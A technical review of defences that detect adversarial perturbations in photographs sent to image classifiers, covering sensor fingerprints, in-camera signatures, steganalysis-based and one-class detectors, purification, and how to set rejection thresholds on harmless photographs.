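JPEG rounds the finest of its 64 wave patterns most coarsely. A fingerprint estimated from JPEGs is therefore badly distorted in those patterns, whereas one estimated from uncompressed pictures is almost equally strong in all 64. The owner posts only JPEGs, keeps the uncompressed pictures private, and asks for an uncompressed image whenever a match matters. The test then uses only the finest patterns, which carry what Quiring and colleagues call the fragile fingerprint. If *i* and *j* number the patterns from 1 to 8 in each direction, the filter keeps those with

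$$i + j > 8 + c$$

With *c* = 1 it keeps 28 patterns, and with *c* = 3 it keeps 15.

The fragile part is still enough to identify a camera. On 1,442 uncompressed photographs from six cameras, 28 patterns worked as well as all 64, and detection was almost perfect up to *c* = 4. Quiring and colleagues collected more than 1.4 million JPEGs from Twitter, Flickr and three other sites and found an average quality setting of 83.5. At quality 85 and *c* = 3, a forger with 4,648 of the owner's JPEGs could not produce a match at any strength. At quality 100 the forgery succeeded, so the owner has to avoid posting pictures at full quality.

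The defence is much less useful against someone who perturbs a genuine picture. If the attacker intercepts the camera's uncompressed image, adds noise and saves the result as a PNG, the fragile fingerprint is still there. Noise with random signs is equally strong in all 64 patterns. In the worked example, using 15 patterns instead of 64 would therefore leave the correlation unchanged and reduce the PCE to about a quarter for both clean and attacked images. Smooth noise, which some generators produce, is weak in the finest patterns and would be harder to detect there. One advantage of the fragile test is that its scores should vary less from picture to picture, because the finest patterns contain less of the scene. The test will reject any image saved as an ordinary JPEG, whether or not it was attacked.

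### Different software, different fingerprint

All of this assumes that new images have gone through the same processing as the reference photographs. Joshi, Korus and colleagues (2020), in *Empirical Evaluation of PRNU Fingerprint Variation for Mismatched Imaging Pipelines*, tested what happens when the processing differs. They took raw files from four Nikon and Canon cameras and developed them with ten photo-processing programs and three neural networks. For each camera they estimated one fingerprint per pipeline, always from the same 60 pictures.

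Fingerprints from different pipelines had an average correlation of only 0.38, where 1 is a perfect match. Conditions were favourable, with default settings and no scaling or compression. The sensor was the same throughout, so the differences came entirely from software.

The PCE also fell when the test image and the fingerprint came from different pipelines, by 50% on average for squares of 256 by 256 pixels. In the worked example, FGSM in poor light reduces the score by about half too. An operator who sees the score halve can't tell from that alone whether someone has attacked the image or updated the camera's software.

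The averages hide large differences between programs. For a Nikon D7000, with a fingerprint estimated using the LibRaw software, Joshi and colleagues found these median scores on squares of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels:

| Software that processed the test image | Median PCE |
|---|---|
| LibRaw | 3,538 |
| Affinity Photo | 3,802 |
| Small neural network imitating a standard pipeline | 769 |
| RawTherapee | 11 |
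| Capture One | 10 |

RawTherapee and Capture One failed completely on both Nikon cameras, though not on the Canons. Joshi and colleagues suspect that the two programs slightly warp Nikon pictures while cropping them, so the fingerprint no longer lines up. Such a change is invisible to a viewer but would make the detector reject every picture.

An operator should therefore estimate the fingerprint from images that have passed through the complete working pipeline, keep the software version fixed, and repeat the estimate after any update. This is manageable for one industrial camera but hardly practical for a photo-upload service.

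### Patterns that cameras share

Mismatched software makes the right camera look wrong. Shared patterns cause the opposite error, in which a picture from another device seems to match.

Nisar Bhat and Bianchi (2022), in *Investigating Inconsistencies in PRNU-Based Camera Identification*, studied this in 4,643 photographs that 67 Flickr users had taken with Samsung, Huawei and Xiaomi phones. They add a term ε to the usual image model to represent a pattern that the manufacturer's processing leaves in some pictures. Because phones of the same model share this pattern, two affected pictures can match even though different sensors took them. In their Galaxy A50 sample, 84 of 209 pictures were affected, and 96.6% of the comparisons between affected pictures from different phones exceeded the threshold. The fit was much poorer for some Huawei settings, possibly because different shooting modes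 leave different patterns. The problem didn't occur at the highest resolution of the two Huawei models.

Nisar Bhat and Bianchi tried two ways of screening out affected pictures. A classifier trained on the relations between neighbouring pixels correctly classified all the unaffected pictures in its test set and 98.8% of the affected ones, but it needs training pictures from the exact phone model. A check for a metadata tag that marks a "directly photographed image" was right 84% to 89% of the time, and only on Samsung phones. Screening matters most for the reference photographs, because if they contain ε, the estimated fingerprint will too, and the test will partly detect the phone model.

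Editing software can create the same problem on any camera. Butora and Bas found false matches for the Leica Q2 in pictures from five of seven sources. Metadata from all five showed that Adobe Lightroom or Photoshop had processed the files. When these programs convert a picture to 8 bits per colour, they usually add a faint pattern that repeats every 128 pixels. Adobe told the researchers that this is dithering, which prevents visible bands in smooth areas such as skies. The pattern changes with the picture's content, the computer's processor and the JPEG settings, so subtracting one stored copy doesn't remove it. Butora and Bas eliminated the false matches by estimating the pattern separately for each set of reference pictures.

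Generated pictures can also pass the test. *Boon or Bane* reports a false-positive rate of 61% for images from Adobe's Firefly generator at the standard PCE threshold of 60. This threshold is therefore too low to detect perturbations and no longer dependable for its original purpose either.

### Checking the picture against a depth map

An operator who controls the camera can also record the distance to each point in the scene. Lu, Issaranon and Forsyth (2017), in *SafetyNet*, proposed SceneProof, in which a neural network judges whether a colour picture is consistent with a depth map, a second image that stores these distances. They reasoned that a depth map is hard to edit convincingly, especially when it must also agree with the picture.

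The genuine pairs of colour pictures and depth maps came from a Kinect depth camera in living rooms and bedrooms. To make fake pairs, Lu and colleagues swapped depth maps between pictures, shifted them, inserted rectangles from elsewhere, or used software to estimate depth from the colour picture alone. A second detector, SafetyNet, checks the network's later layers for unusual patterns of activity and rejects inputs that seem designed to fool the network.

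Without an attack, the main version rejected 9.4% of genuine pairs and accepted 9.7% of fakes. Both rates are high for a working system. When attackers knew about the detector and could use the network's gradients, it accepted 16.3% of fakes, compared with 32.8% for the same network without SafetyNet. It sometimes did worse on types of fake that were missing from the training data, accepting as real about 28% of the test frames from *Sintel*, a computer-animated film with exact depth data.

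SafetyNet's resistance to informed attackers may not hold against better attacks. The detector converts the network's activity into coarse codes and compares them with stored examples, which leaves an attacker with almost no gradient to follow. Lu and colleagues smoothed these steps so that their own attack would have a gradient to use, and it still mostly failed. But defensive distillation also seemed strong until Carlini and Wagner got around its unusable gradients.

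SceneProof's depth check can help reject generated images and pictures substituted from elsewhere, but small adversarial noise aimed at another classifier could easily pass it. A perturbation of 8 levels doesn't change where objects are in the scene, so the depth map of a perturbed photograph is still correct.

### Signing the image in the camera

A digital signature can reveal changes to an image file without using noise statistics. The camera computes a hash of the file, a short number that changes unpredictably if even one bit changes, and signs the hash with a secret key stored in the camera. Anyone with the matching public key can then check the file.

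For an operator who controls both the camera and the classifier, checking the image's signature is far more sensitive than fingerprint matching. Changing one pixel by one level invalidates the signature, so the check catches the faintest Carlini-Wagner noise as reliably as FGSM. It also raises no false alarms on unchanged files. Harmless resizing or recompression invalidates the signature too, so the operator has to check the original file before resizing or recompressing it.

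A valid signature proves that someone with the secret key signed exactly this file. If the key has never left the camera, and the camera signs only what its own sensor records, the file has not changed since capture. The signature doesn't prove that the scene was real or that the classifier will label the image correctly, since the camera will also sign a photograph of a perturbed object.

Content Credentials, an open standard, extend this idea to pictures that pass through several programs by attaching a signed record of where an image came from and how software has edited it. An editing program can add its own signed entry, so a perturbed image may carry valid credentials if the program that saved it signed last. An operator who wants to exclude perturbations should accept only files whose current pixels the camera signed.

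Leica began selling a camera with built-in Content Credentials in 2023, and Google added them to the camera app of its Pixel 10 phone in 2025. But many older cameras and phones can't sign their pictures, and social networks often delete the metadata that holds the credentials. A valid camera signature is therefore good evidence that nobody has altered the file, but the lack of one isn't evidence of an attack.

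## Testing an image when the camera is unknown

A photo-upload service has no reference pictures from its users' phones, so it can't check an image for a particular sensor's fingerprint, and many of the files it receives carry no camera signature. It can still check whether an image has the fine structure that photographs usually have. Some tests measure noise residuals with methods from steganalysis, the detection of messages hidden in pictures. Others measure how much of an image consists of patterns that are rare in ordinary images. Still others model the features of photographs and reject images that are improbable under the model. Whether a test needs examples of attacks affects which attacks it catches and which images it wrongly rejects.

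### One filter on a small patch

An adversarial attack changes many pixel values slightly, as does a program that hides a message in a picture. *Detecting Adversarial Examples* (Schöttle, Schlögl and colleagues, 2018) therefore uses one of the simplest and earliest tests for hidden messages. The test predicts each pixel's value from its eight neighbours and measures the error. The prediction is half the sum of the neighbours above, below, left and right, minus a quarter of the sum of the diagonal neighbours.

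Here is a small patch of smooth sky, before and after an attack that changes every value by 8 levels:

$$\begin{pmatrix}100&102&104\\101&103&105\\102&104&106\end{pmatrix} \qquad \begin{pmatrix}108&110&112\\93&111&97\\110&112&98\end{pmatrix}$$

In the clean patch, the prediction for the centre is

$$\tfrac12(102+101+105+104)-\tfrac14(100+104+102+106)=206-103=103$$

which is exactly right, so the residual is 0. In the perturbed patch, the prediction is 206 − 107 = 99 and the actual value is 111, so the residual is 12. The filter has removed the scene's smooth gradient and enlarged the noise. For independent noise of size σ, the typical residual is

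$$\sigma\sqrt{1+4\times\tfrac14+4\times\tfrac1{16}}=1.5\,\sigma$$

Edges and textures also leave large residuals, so the method weights each pixel in proportion to 1/(5 + *s*²), where *s*² is the variance of its neighbours. A pixel in smooth sky with a variance of 4 counts about 100 times as much as one in fur with a variance of 900.

Demosaicing makes this filter more useful for photographs than you would expect from the factor of 1.5. Neighbouring values in a demosaiced picture share some of their noise, and the filter cancels much of this shared noise. The table shows the results, in levels, of applying the filter to the green values from the earlier demosaicing example, averaged over recorded and computed pixels.

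| | Noise, clean | Noise, attacked | Residual, clean | Residual, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good light | 1.4 | 8.1 | 0.8 | 12.0 |
| Poor light | 5.9 | 9.9 | 3.3 | 12.5 |

In poor light, the attack makes the noise 1.7 times as strong but the residual 3.7 times as strong. An unperturbed photograph would need to be extremely dark, with about 23 electrons per pixel at mid-grey, to match the residual of the attacked daylight picture. Sharpening or shrinking the picture would narrow this gap.

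The quietest attacks remain a problem, since Carlini-Wagner noise of 0.16 levels would raise the daylight residual by only about 4%.

Schöttle and colleagues tested their method only on MNIST digits, which have no camera traces. They set the threshold at the highest score among 50,000 clean training images, and no clean test image exceeded it. Against PGD attacks on an ordinary network, the method detected 52.9% of adversarial images at a budget of 0.10 on the 0-to-1 scale (about 26 levels), 98.2% at 0.15 and 100% at 0.20. It detected none at 0.01 or 0.05. The budget common for photographs, 8 levels or about 0.03, lies between those two.

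The detector also did much worse when the attack targeted an adversarially trained network, detecting 4.7% of images at 0.30 and 84.8% at 0.40. Schöttle and colleagues observed that these attacks change neighbouring pixels more uniformly, which keeps each pixel closer to its predicted value. The trained network correctly classified most of the images that the detector missed, so the accuracy of the two combined never fell below 96%.

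A tester who tries this on photographs should square the residuals before averaging them. The published score averages them with their signs, and in a photograph the positive and negative residuals would largely cancel.

### From one filter to thousands of features

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Detection based Defense against Adversarial Examples from the Steganalysis Point of View*, replaced the single score with a detailed description of how neighbouring pixels relate. Their smaller set of features, SPAM (subtractive pixel adjacency matrix), is based on the differences between neighbours. For example, if four pixels in a row have values 100, 102, 101 and 101, subtracting each value from the one before it gives differences of −2, 1 and 0. SPAM records how often a difference of 0 follows −2 and 1, and does the same for every combination of three differences between −3 and 3. There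 are 7³ = 343 combinations, recorded once for horizontal and vertical neighbours and again for diagonal ones, which gives 686 features.

Dense noise changes these features greatly. If an attack randomly raises or lowers each of four neighbouring pixels by 8 levels, all four move in the same direction one time in eight. Otherwise, at least one difference between neighbours changes by 16 and falls outside the range from −3 to 3. An attack that alters a few per cent of the values by one level does not change most combinations.

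The larger set, the spatial rich model, has 34,671 features. It predicts each pixel in 45 ways, rounds the residuals to a few values and counts how often each group of four neighbouring residuals occurs.

Both sets feed an ensemble of simple linear classifiers, each trained on a random selection of features. Liu and colleagues used 40,000 ImageNet photographs and versions of them perturbed to fool VGG-16. They used 25,000 photographs for training and 10,000 for testing. The table gives the detection rate followed by the false-alarm rate. SafetyNet is Lu and colleagues' detector from the previous section, and the enhanced rich model is explained below.

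| Attack | SPAM | Rich model | Enhanced rich model | SafetyNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, 2 levels | 94.3% / 5.1% | 97.9% / 2.4% | 98.1% / 1.9% | 82.6% / 16.6% |
| FGSM, 8 levels | 97.1% / 2.9% | 99.0% / 1.1% | 99.4% / 0.7% | 95.4% / 5.1% |
| I-FGSM, 8 levels | 96.0% / 3.9% | 98.1% / 2.0% | 98.8% / 1.2% | 93.3% / 6.4% |
| DeepFool | 84.8% / 14.5% | 94.9% / 5.6% | 95.3% / 5.0% | 60.1% / 41.6% |
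| Carlini-Wagner | 67.8% / 30.4% | 90.9% / 11.9% | 93.4% / 7.7% | 51.9% / 46.7% |

The rich model's result on Carlini-Wagner noise is impressive because that noise is so faint that it barely changes a simple average. But a service using the model to check a million harmless photographs a day would wrongly reject about 119,000 of them.

The enhanced version gives more weight to pixels that an attack is likely to change. It estimates which ones by attacking the received image itself, aiming at 100 randomly chosen labels, and averaging the sizes of the gradients or changes. For FGSM, that takes 100 gradient calculations. For the Carlini-Wagner attack, it takes 100 complete attacks on every image, which is far too much computation for an upload service. The method also requires access to the classifier that the attacker is trying to fool.

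Each of these detectors was tested on the same attack it was trained on. Because a defender won't know the attack in advance, Liu and colleagues suggest running a series of detectors, one for each common attack. This can produce more false alarms than a single detector would. If a service ran the enhanced detectors for FGSM at 8 levels, I-FGSM, DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner, and rejected any image that at least one of them flagged, it would reject between 7.7% and 14.6% of harmless images, depending on how much the detectors' errors overlapped.

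Liu and colleagues also don't say whether they rounded the perturbed images to whole levels, which matters most for the quiet attacks. They argue that attackers can't easily target the detector because it isn't a neural network. This argument is weaker than it sounds, because *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent* (2021) attacks a neural network trained on SPAM features instead of the detector itself.

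### A network with two inputs

*Detecting adversarial examples by additional evidence from noise domain* (Gao, Yu and colleagues, 2021) combines steganalysis filters with a neural network. One branch of the network receives the colour image, and the other receives the output of three filters from the rich model. A final stage combines the outputs of both branches and labels the image clean or adversarial.

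They chose these filters because attacks make neighbouring pixels less alike. On ImageNet pictures, the total difference between neighbours was 21% higher after FGSM, 15% higher after PGD and 8% higher after I-FGSM. These increases are modest, and an unaltered photograph of gravel could easily have a higher total than a perturbed photograph of the sky, so the network has to learn where in an image such differences are normal.

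The ImageNet test used ten categories, with 13,000 training photographs and 500 test photographs. Gao and colleagues trained the detector on one attack at a time, then tested it on five. The columns below give the detection rates at a budget of 8 levels. The SPSA attack estimates gradients from the model's scores.

| Trained on | FGSM | MI-FGSM | PGD | SPSA | I-FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 99.8% | 100% | 99.8% | 99.4% | 94.4% |
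| MI-FGSM | 98.2% | 96.4% | 73.2% | 72.2% | 79.4% |
| I-FGSM | 69.5% | 68.8% | 69.7% | 64.2% | 69.9% |

I-FGSM differs from PGD only in lacking a random start, yet training on it gave a much worse detector, even against I-FGSM itself. A detector's ability to generalise therefore depends a good deal on which attack it is trained on. All five test attacks make fairly dense noise with a fixed budget. Generalising from PGD to FGSM is much easier than generalising to the Carlini-Wagner attack, which was not among them.

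Detection also depends on which classifier the attack targets. When tested on images made for Inception v3, the detector trained on PGD images made for VGG-16 caught 98.4% of PGD images, but only 70.7% of FGSM images and 50.7% of I-FGSM images. Detectors that use a classifier's inner layers transferred even less well. One caught 91.3% of PGD images made for VGG-16 but only 11.8% of those made for MobileNet.

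The filtered branch is most useful when the noise is weak. At a budget of 2 levels, a detector using only the filtered images caught 88.8% of PGD images, compared with 70.2% for both branches together and 31.0% for the colour image alone. Adding the colour branch made the detector worse at this budget, but it helped against most attacks at 8 levels.

Gao and colleagues report no false-alarm rates, but their other figures put a lower limit on them. They give the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the chance that a random perturbed image gets a higher score than a random clean one. The ROC curve plots the detection rate against the false-alarm rate and never falls. If the detector's threshold gives a detection rate *t* and a false-alarm rate *f*, the curve stays at or above *t* from *f* to 1, so

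$$\text{AUC} \ge t\,(1-f) \quad\Rightarrow\quad f \ge 1-\frac{\text{AUC}}{t}$$

Against SPSA at 6 levels, the two-branch detector had a detection rate of 98.8% and an AUC of 0.946, which together imply a false-alarm rate of at least 4.3%. For the filtered branch alone, the detection rate against PGD at 2 levels and the AUC of 0.826 imply a false-alarm rate of at least 7.0%. This assumes that each pair of figures comes from the same scores on the same images. If so, the high detection rates in the table come with false-alarm rates that the paper doesn't show, well above the 1% that Carlini and Wagner consider too high for a working system.

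Neither Liu's team nor Gao's reports running the random-noise control described earlier, so their detectors may simply be responding to noise.

### Patterns that are rare in natural images

Experts in steganalysis designed the filters above. Software can also find statistical regularities in natural images automatically, the simplest being that neighbouring pixels usually have similar values. Principal component analysis (PCA) turns a collection of images into a list of patterns, ranked by how much the images vary along each one, from broad differences between light and dark down to the rarest patterns.

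An example with two neighbouring pixels shows why the last patterns are useful. Suppose each pixel varies by 50 levels (one standard deviation) across a collection of photographs, and the two have a correlation of 0.99. PCA finds one pattern in which both pixels brighten, with a standard deviation of about 70 levels, and another in which one brightens while the other darkens, with a standard deviation of 5. Raising both pixels by 8 levels shifts the pair 11.3 levels along the first pattern, or 0.16 standard deviations. Raising one and lowering the other by 8 shifts the pair equally far along the second pattern, but that is 2.3 standard deviations.

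Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *Early Methods for Detecting Adversarial Images*, built a detector on this difference in three steps:

1. Compute the average μ and the principal components *U* of the training images, along with the variance Λ of each component.
2. Express a new image *x* in terms of those components, dividing each coefficient by its usual standard deviation:
$$z=\Lambda^{-1/2}U^\top(x-\mu)$$
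3. Measure the variance of the lowest-ranked coefficients, and flag the image if it is unusually high.

For CIFAR-10, the detector used coefficients 2,500 through 3,072. It needs no attack examples, because the components come from clean images and the threshold can too.

It separated FGSM images from clean ones perfectly on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet. Every FGSM image had a variance more than ten standard deviations from the average for clean images. On iterative attacks with smaller steps, the AUC was 100% on MNIST, 92.8% on CIFAR-10 and 92.4% on Tiny-ImageNet. An AUC of 92% means that a random clean image outscores a random perturbed one about once in 13 pairs, so a service would have to accept many false alarms or miss many attacks.

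Hendrycks and Gimpel also tried to build attacks that kept the variance normal. They produced no adversarial MNIST digits and failed on 92% of CIFAR-10 images. But this was an early attempt, and Liu and colleagues later described the detection method as effective only for MNIST.

This method is awkward to scale up to photographs because step 1 needs a table of about 22.7 billion covariances for an image with 150,528 values. A tester could apply PCA to small patches instead, where the lowest-ranked components would mostly be very fine patterns. These components would act much like high-pass filters learned from data and, like those filters, would also give noisy photographs high scores.

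### A model trained only on photographs

The most recent of these detectors also learns its features from photographs. Zhong, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Supervised AI-Generated Image Detection*, call it SDAIE, for self-supervised detection of AI-generated images using EXIF metadata. EXIF is the record of settings that a camera stores in a picture's file, such as the camera model and exposure time. SDAIE uses this record only in training and afterwards examines only the pixels, so editing or deleting the metadata doesn't help an attacker.

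It works like this:

1. **Scrambled patches.** The software cuts the picture into patches of 64 by 64 pixels and discards their positions. The network can't tell which patch was the sky and which was the grass, so the layout of the scene is of little use to it.
2. **High-pass filters.** It applies 30 filters to each patch. These are rotated versions of seven basic patterns from the rich model, and they remove most of the remaining scene while keeping the fine noise.
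3. **Features.** A neural network turns the filtered patches into 528 numbers. It doesn't average its intermediate measurements, because averages of high-pass residuals are close to zero whatever the image. Instead, it records how the measurements vary together.
4. **Camera settings.** During training, the network uses these numbers to predict 14 settings. Seven are categories, including the maker, the model and whether the flash fired. The other seven, including ISO, aperture and focal length, have an order.
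5. **Mixture model.** The developer discards the predictions, keeps the 528 numbers and fits a probability distribution to those of ordinary photographs.
6. **Rejection.** The detector rejects a new image if its numbers are improbable under that distribution.

For settings with an order, the network compares two photographs instead of predicting an exact value. It gives each photograph a score *g* and converts the difference into a probability:

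$$P(x \text{ has the higher setting})=\Phi\!\left(\frac{g(x)-g(y)}{\sqrt2}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative probability of a standard bell curve. If an ISO 400 photograph scores 1.4 and an ISO 100 photograph scores 0, the network gives an 84% probability that the first has the higher ISO. Training then pushes the probability towards 100%. Ranking worked slightly better than predicting the numbers directly, raising SDAIE's average accuracy from 79.6% to 81.0%.

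The distribution in step 5 is a Gaussian mixture, a weighted sum of several bell-shaped clusters:

$$p(v)=\sum_{k=1}^{5}\pi_k\,\mathcal N(v;\mu_k,\Sigma_k)$$

where *v* is the list of 528 numbers, and each cluster has a weight π, a centre μ and a shape Σ. Several clusters are necessary because normal photographs come in different kinds. Suppose a feature takes values near 0 for one kind of phone and near 10 for another, each with a standard deviation of 1. A single bell curve would treat 5 as the most typical value, although neither phone produces it. A mixture of two equal clusters makes 5 over 100,000 times less probable than 0 or 10.

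Zhong and colleagues trained the network on 930,000 photographs from a Flickr collection and fitted the mixture to 10,000 photographs from two other collections, ImageNet and LSUN. They set the threshold to reject about 2% of those 10,000.

### SDAIE's results

Zhong and colleagues tested two versions of the detector on images from 17 generators. The first, SDAIE, was trained without any generated images. The second also trains on 360,000 photographs and 360,000 images from one generator, ProGAN, with a penalty that keeps its features close to SDAIE's. The accuracy figures count both photographs and generated images.

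| | SDAIE | Two-class version |
|---|---|---|
| Eight GAN generators, average | 71.7% | 93.7% |
| Nine diffusion generators, average | 89.3% | 94.8% |
| Lowest result | 55.3% (GauGAN) | 84.0% (GauGAN) |
| Highest result | 93.2% (Glide) | 100% (ProGAN and StarGAN) |

SDAIE's average accuracy over all 17 tests was 81.0%. If half of the test images were photographs and the detector wrongly rejected 2% of them, it detected about 64% of generated images overall and only 13% of GauGAN's. That is respectable for a detector trained without generated images, but far from reliable. The photographs in eight of the nine diffusion tests also came from ImageNet, one of the two collections used to fit the mixture, so photographs uploaded from thousands of phones would be a harder test.

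Removing the high-pass filters lowered SDAIE's accuracy from 81.0% to 66.8%, while restoring the patches to their original positions lowered it only to 80.6%. A mixture model fitted to features from CLIP, a network that matches pictures to text, reached 53.3%, little better than chance. CLIP's features mainly describe what a picture shows, and generated pictures now show convincing scenes.

The two-class version averaged 94.8% on images from seven recent sources, including the generators FLUX.1, Qwen-Image and Midjourney version 7. The best competing method in that test averaged 84.2%.

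However, ordinary processing lowered its accuracy from 94.3% to 78.5% after JPEG compression at quality 95, to 76.7% after a slight blur and to 79.5% at half size, even though its training included all three kinds of change. Quality 95 is mild compression compared with the average quality of 83.5 that Quiring and colleagues found online.

### Whether SDAIE would notice a perturbation

None of these tests shows that SDAIE can detect a small adversarial perturbation. Zhong and colleagues built it to find images that no camera took, and the only changes they made to finished images were compression, blurring and shrinking.

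It might, because its filters are closely related to the ones Liu and Gao used to detect FGSM and PGD noise, and noise of 8 levels should change the filtered patches a great deal. It also records how the measurements vary together, which should capture a loss of correlation between neighbouring pixels.

But a perturbed photograph, unlike a generated image, still has camera traces beneath the added noise. SDAIE also has to treat a wide range of noise levels as normal, since ISO is one of the settings it learns to predict. In the earlier example, a daylight photograph perturbed by 8 levels had as much noise as one taken with 240 electrons per pixel instead of 5,000. If the daylight photograph was taken at ISO 100, matching its brightness with that little light would require an ISO of about 2,100, which is ordinary for an evening photograph. Whether SDAIE rejects the perturbed photograph would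 then depend on features other than the amount of noise.

A tester can run SDAIE, without retraining it, on clean, randomly perturbed and adversarial versions of the same photographs to see whether it detects the adversarial ones. If it accepts all three versions, it may still be useful against unrestricted attacks that generate a whole picture, because those are much closer to what Zhong and colleagues tested.

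### Rebuilding the picture through a camera pipeline

The camera pipeline can also help remove a perturbation. *All You Need is RAW* (Zhang, Dong and Heide, 2021) describes a purification method that converts a finished picture back into the raw values a sensor might have recorded, then develops those values into a new picture.

One network, *F*, estimates the raw values. A second network, *G*, develops them, and so does *S*, a conventional pipeline with no neural network. The classifier receives a weighted average of the two results:

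$$I=\omega\,G(F(I'))+(1-\omega)\,S(F(I'))$$

where *I*′ is the image received and ω sets the balance between them. To train *F*, Zhang and colleagues used pairs of raw files and finished pictures. The network had to recover the same raw values from each finished picture with and without added Gaussian noise, so it learned to ignore small disturbances. The training used no adversarial images.

This approach relies on natural raw images having a structure that an attack on the finished picture doesn't preserve. Zhang and colleagues report that it significantly outperformed existing defences for classifying images and for outlining and locating objects, on ImageNet and COCO, a collection of everyday scenes. They included *S* partly because an attacker can't compute gradients through it, but the history of defensive distillation is a reason not to rely on that.

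Purification suits an operator who would rather not turn customers away, but it raises no alert, so the operator may never learn of an attack.

The service could classify the image before and after purification and raise an alert if the labels differ. Hendrycks and Gimpel tried something similar on MNIST, measuring how much an image differed from a network's reconstruction of it, and reached an AUC of 96.2%. Liu and colleagues suggest combining the two defences in the opposite order, with the detector first. Images it doesn't flag go straight to the classifier, and only flagged images go through a robust defence. A false alarm then lowers image quality somewhat and adds computing time, but the service doesn't reject the upload.

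### Attack examples or photographs alone

The methods need quite different training data.

| Method | What it measures | Training images | Attack examples needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schöttle and colleagues | Weighted residual of one filter | Clean images, to set the threshold | No |
| Liu and colleagues | 686 or 34,671 neighbour statistics | 25,000 photographs and their perturbed versions | Yes, for each attack |
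| Gao and colleagues | Colour image and three filtered images | 13,000 photographs and their perturbed versions | Yes, from one attack |
| Hendrycks and Gimpel | Variance of the rarest components | Clean images | No |
| SDAIE | Probability of 528 features | 930,000 photographs, then 10,000 for the mixture | No |
| SDAIE, two-class | 528 features and a trained classifier | The same 930,000, then 360,000 photographs and 360,000 generated images | No, but it needs generated images |
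| Zhang and colleagues | Nothing (it rebuilds the image) | Pairs of raw files and finished pictures | No |

The small network that ForensicsSAM uses to spot adversarial artefacts also belongs with the supervised detectors.

A supervised detector is more sensitive than a one-class detector because it learns in training which features to use. Suppose a detector measures 528 independent features, each scaled to a standard deviation of 1, and an attack shifts one of them by 5. A supervised detector that has learned to use that feature catches more than 99% of attacked images at a false-alarm rate of 2%. A one-class detector that adds up the squared deviations of all 528 features gets an average total of 528 for clean images, with a standard deviation of about 32. The attack raises that total by only 25 on average, so at the same false-alarm rate the one-class detector catches about 10% of attacked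 images.

If the next attack shifts a different feature, the supervised detector misses nearly all of it, while the one-class detector still catches 10%. Real detectors are less extreme, as Gao's results from training on PGD show, but the same trade-off applies. A one-class detector also rejects anything rare in its training photographs, including pictures from a new phone and most drawings.

Schöttle's filter and Hendrycks and Gimpel's components offer a compromise. Each uses a statistic that its designers expected attacks to disturb, so the detector needs only clean images. For photographs, the correlation between neighbouring green values and the strength of the high-pass residual are good candidates. A test using a few such measurements avoids most of the dilution in the 528-feature example without depending on one attack's noise. It can still miss an attack that doesn't change those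 measurements, such as Square Attack with its large uniform patches.

It makes sense for an upload service to start with a few chosen statistics and add a supervised detector for the attacks they miss. The developer should leave whole types of attack out of the detector's training and use them to test it. For instance, a detector trained on PGD should be tested on Carlini-Wagner noise, Square Attack and a generator such as AdvGAN.

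## Setting the rejection threshold on real photographs

Every detector in the last two sections gives an image a score, and the operator has to choose a threshold for rejection. The safest way is to set it using only harmless photographs, because the operator can't know what the next attack will look like but can examine ordinary uploads, nearly all of which the threshold has to let through.

### From harmless scores to a threshold

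The procedure has five steps:

1. Collect harmless photographs from the phones, apps and upload routes in use, in roughly the proportions in which they arrive. Split them in two, keeping each person's pictures together.
2. Finish training the detector on other images, then score the first half.
3. Decide what false-alarm rate the service can bear.
4. Set the threshold so that only that share of the scores lies above it.
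5. Check the false-alarm rate on the second half, and only then measure the detection rate on perturbed images.

*Feature Squeezing* (2017) presents a detector that compares a classifier's outputs before and after simplifying an image. It sets the threshold so that no more than 5% of legitimate images exceed it. *Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* (2026) sets its threshold the same way for vision-language models, using 2% as an example.

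Yun, Masukawa and colleagues (2025), in *A Few Large Shifts*, give an exact rule for step 4. Sort the *n* harmless scores from lowest to highest, and let α be the chosen false-alarm rate. The threshold τ is then the score in position *k*:

$$k=\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil,\qquad \tau=S_{(k)}$$

With 5,000 photographs and a rate of 1%, *k* is 4,951, so the detector rejects anything that scores above the 4,951st photograph. If a new harmless photograph comes from the same source as the 5,000, it is equally likely to take any of the 5,001 places in the combined ranking. Fifty of those places lie above the threshold, so the chance of a false alarm is 50/5,001, or just under 1%.

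That is an average over all possible calibration sets, and the rate from any one set can be higher. Yun and colleagues aimed for a false-alarm rate of 5% and repeated the calibration 100 times on CIFAR-10 images. With 100 images per calibration, the actual rate had a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, and in the worst twentieth of the runs it was above 8%. With 1,000 images, the standard deviation was 0.6 points. As a rule of thumb, if *m* calibration photographs lie above the threshold, the relative uncertainty in the false-alarm rate is about 1/√*m*. Ten photographs above the threshold give an uncertainty of about 32%, and a hundred give 10%. Forty pictures of the same dog from the same phone provide much less information than forty unrelated ones.

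*PASA* (2024), which presents another detector of perturbations, warns that a threshold set for a false-alarm rate of 1%, 5% or 10% on one set of images is highly unlikely to give the same rate on another, so step 5 needs fresh photographs. Even if the detector raises no false alarms on 10,000 of them, its true rate could still be 0.03%, or 300 false alarms a day at a service that receives a million harmless uploads daily. The same uncertainty applies to the MNIST test set, which also has 10,000 images and on which Schöttle and colleagues found no false alarms.

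### Why accuracy and AUC mislead

Accuracy hides how a detector's errors divide between false alarms and misses, and it depends on the mix of images in the test. If one upload in 10,000 is an attack, a detector that accepts everything is 99.99% accurate. Papers usually test on a more even mix. *Provable Adversarial Detection* (2026) claims that its detector doesn't mistake natural corruptions for attacks, and supports this with an accuracy of 96.43% and an AUC of 0.99 on CIFAR images with Gaussian noise. If that test had equal numbers of noisy and attacked images, the reported precision and recall imply that the detector wrongly flagged about 3% of the noisy ones. Gaussian noise is only one of the corruptions in that benchmark, which also includes blur, fog and JPEG compression.

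The AUC averages the detection rate over every false-alarm rate from 0 to 100%, but an operator only cares about the first per cent or so. The detection rate at a stated false-alarm rate is therefore more useful. Yun and colleagues report an AUC of 99.99% against AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, but elsewhere in the paper the same method detects 88.9% of AutoAttack images at a 5% false-alarm rate and 93.9% at 50%. These results can't come from the same scores, because a detection rate of 93.9% at a 50% false-alarm rate limits the AUC to 96.9%.

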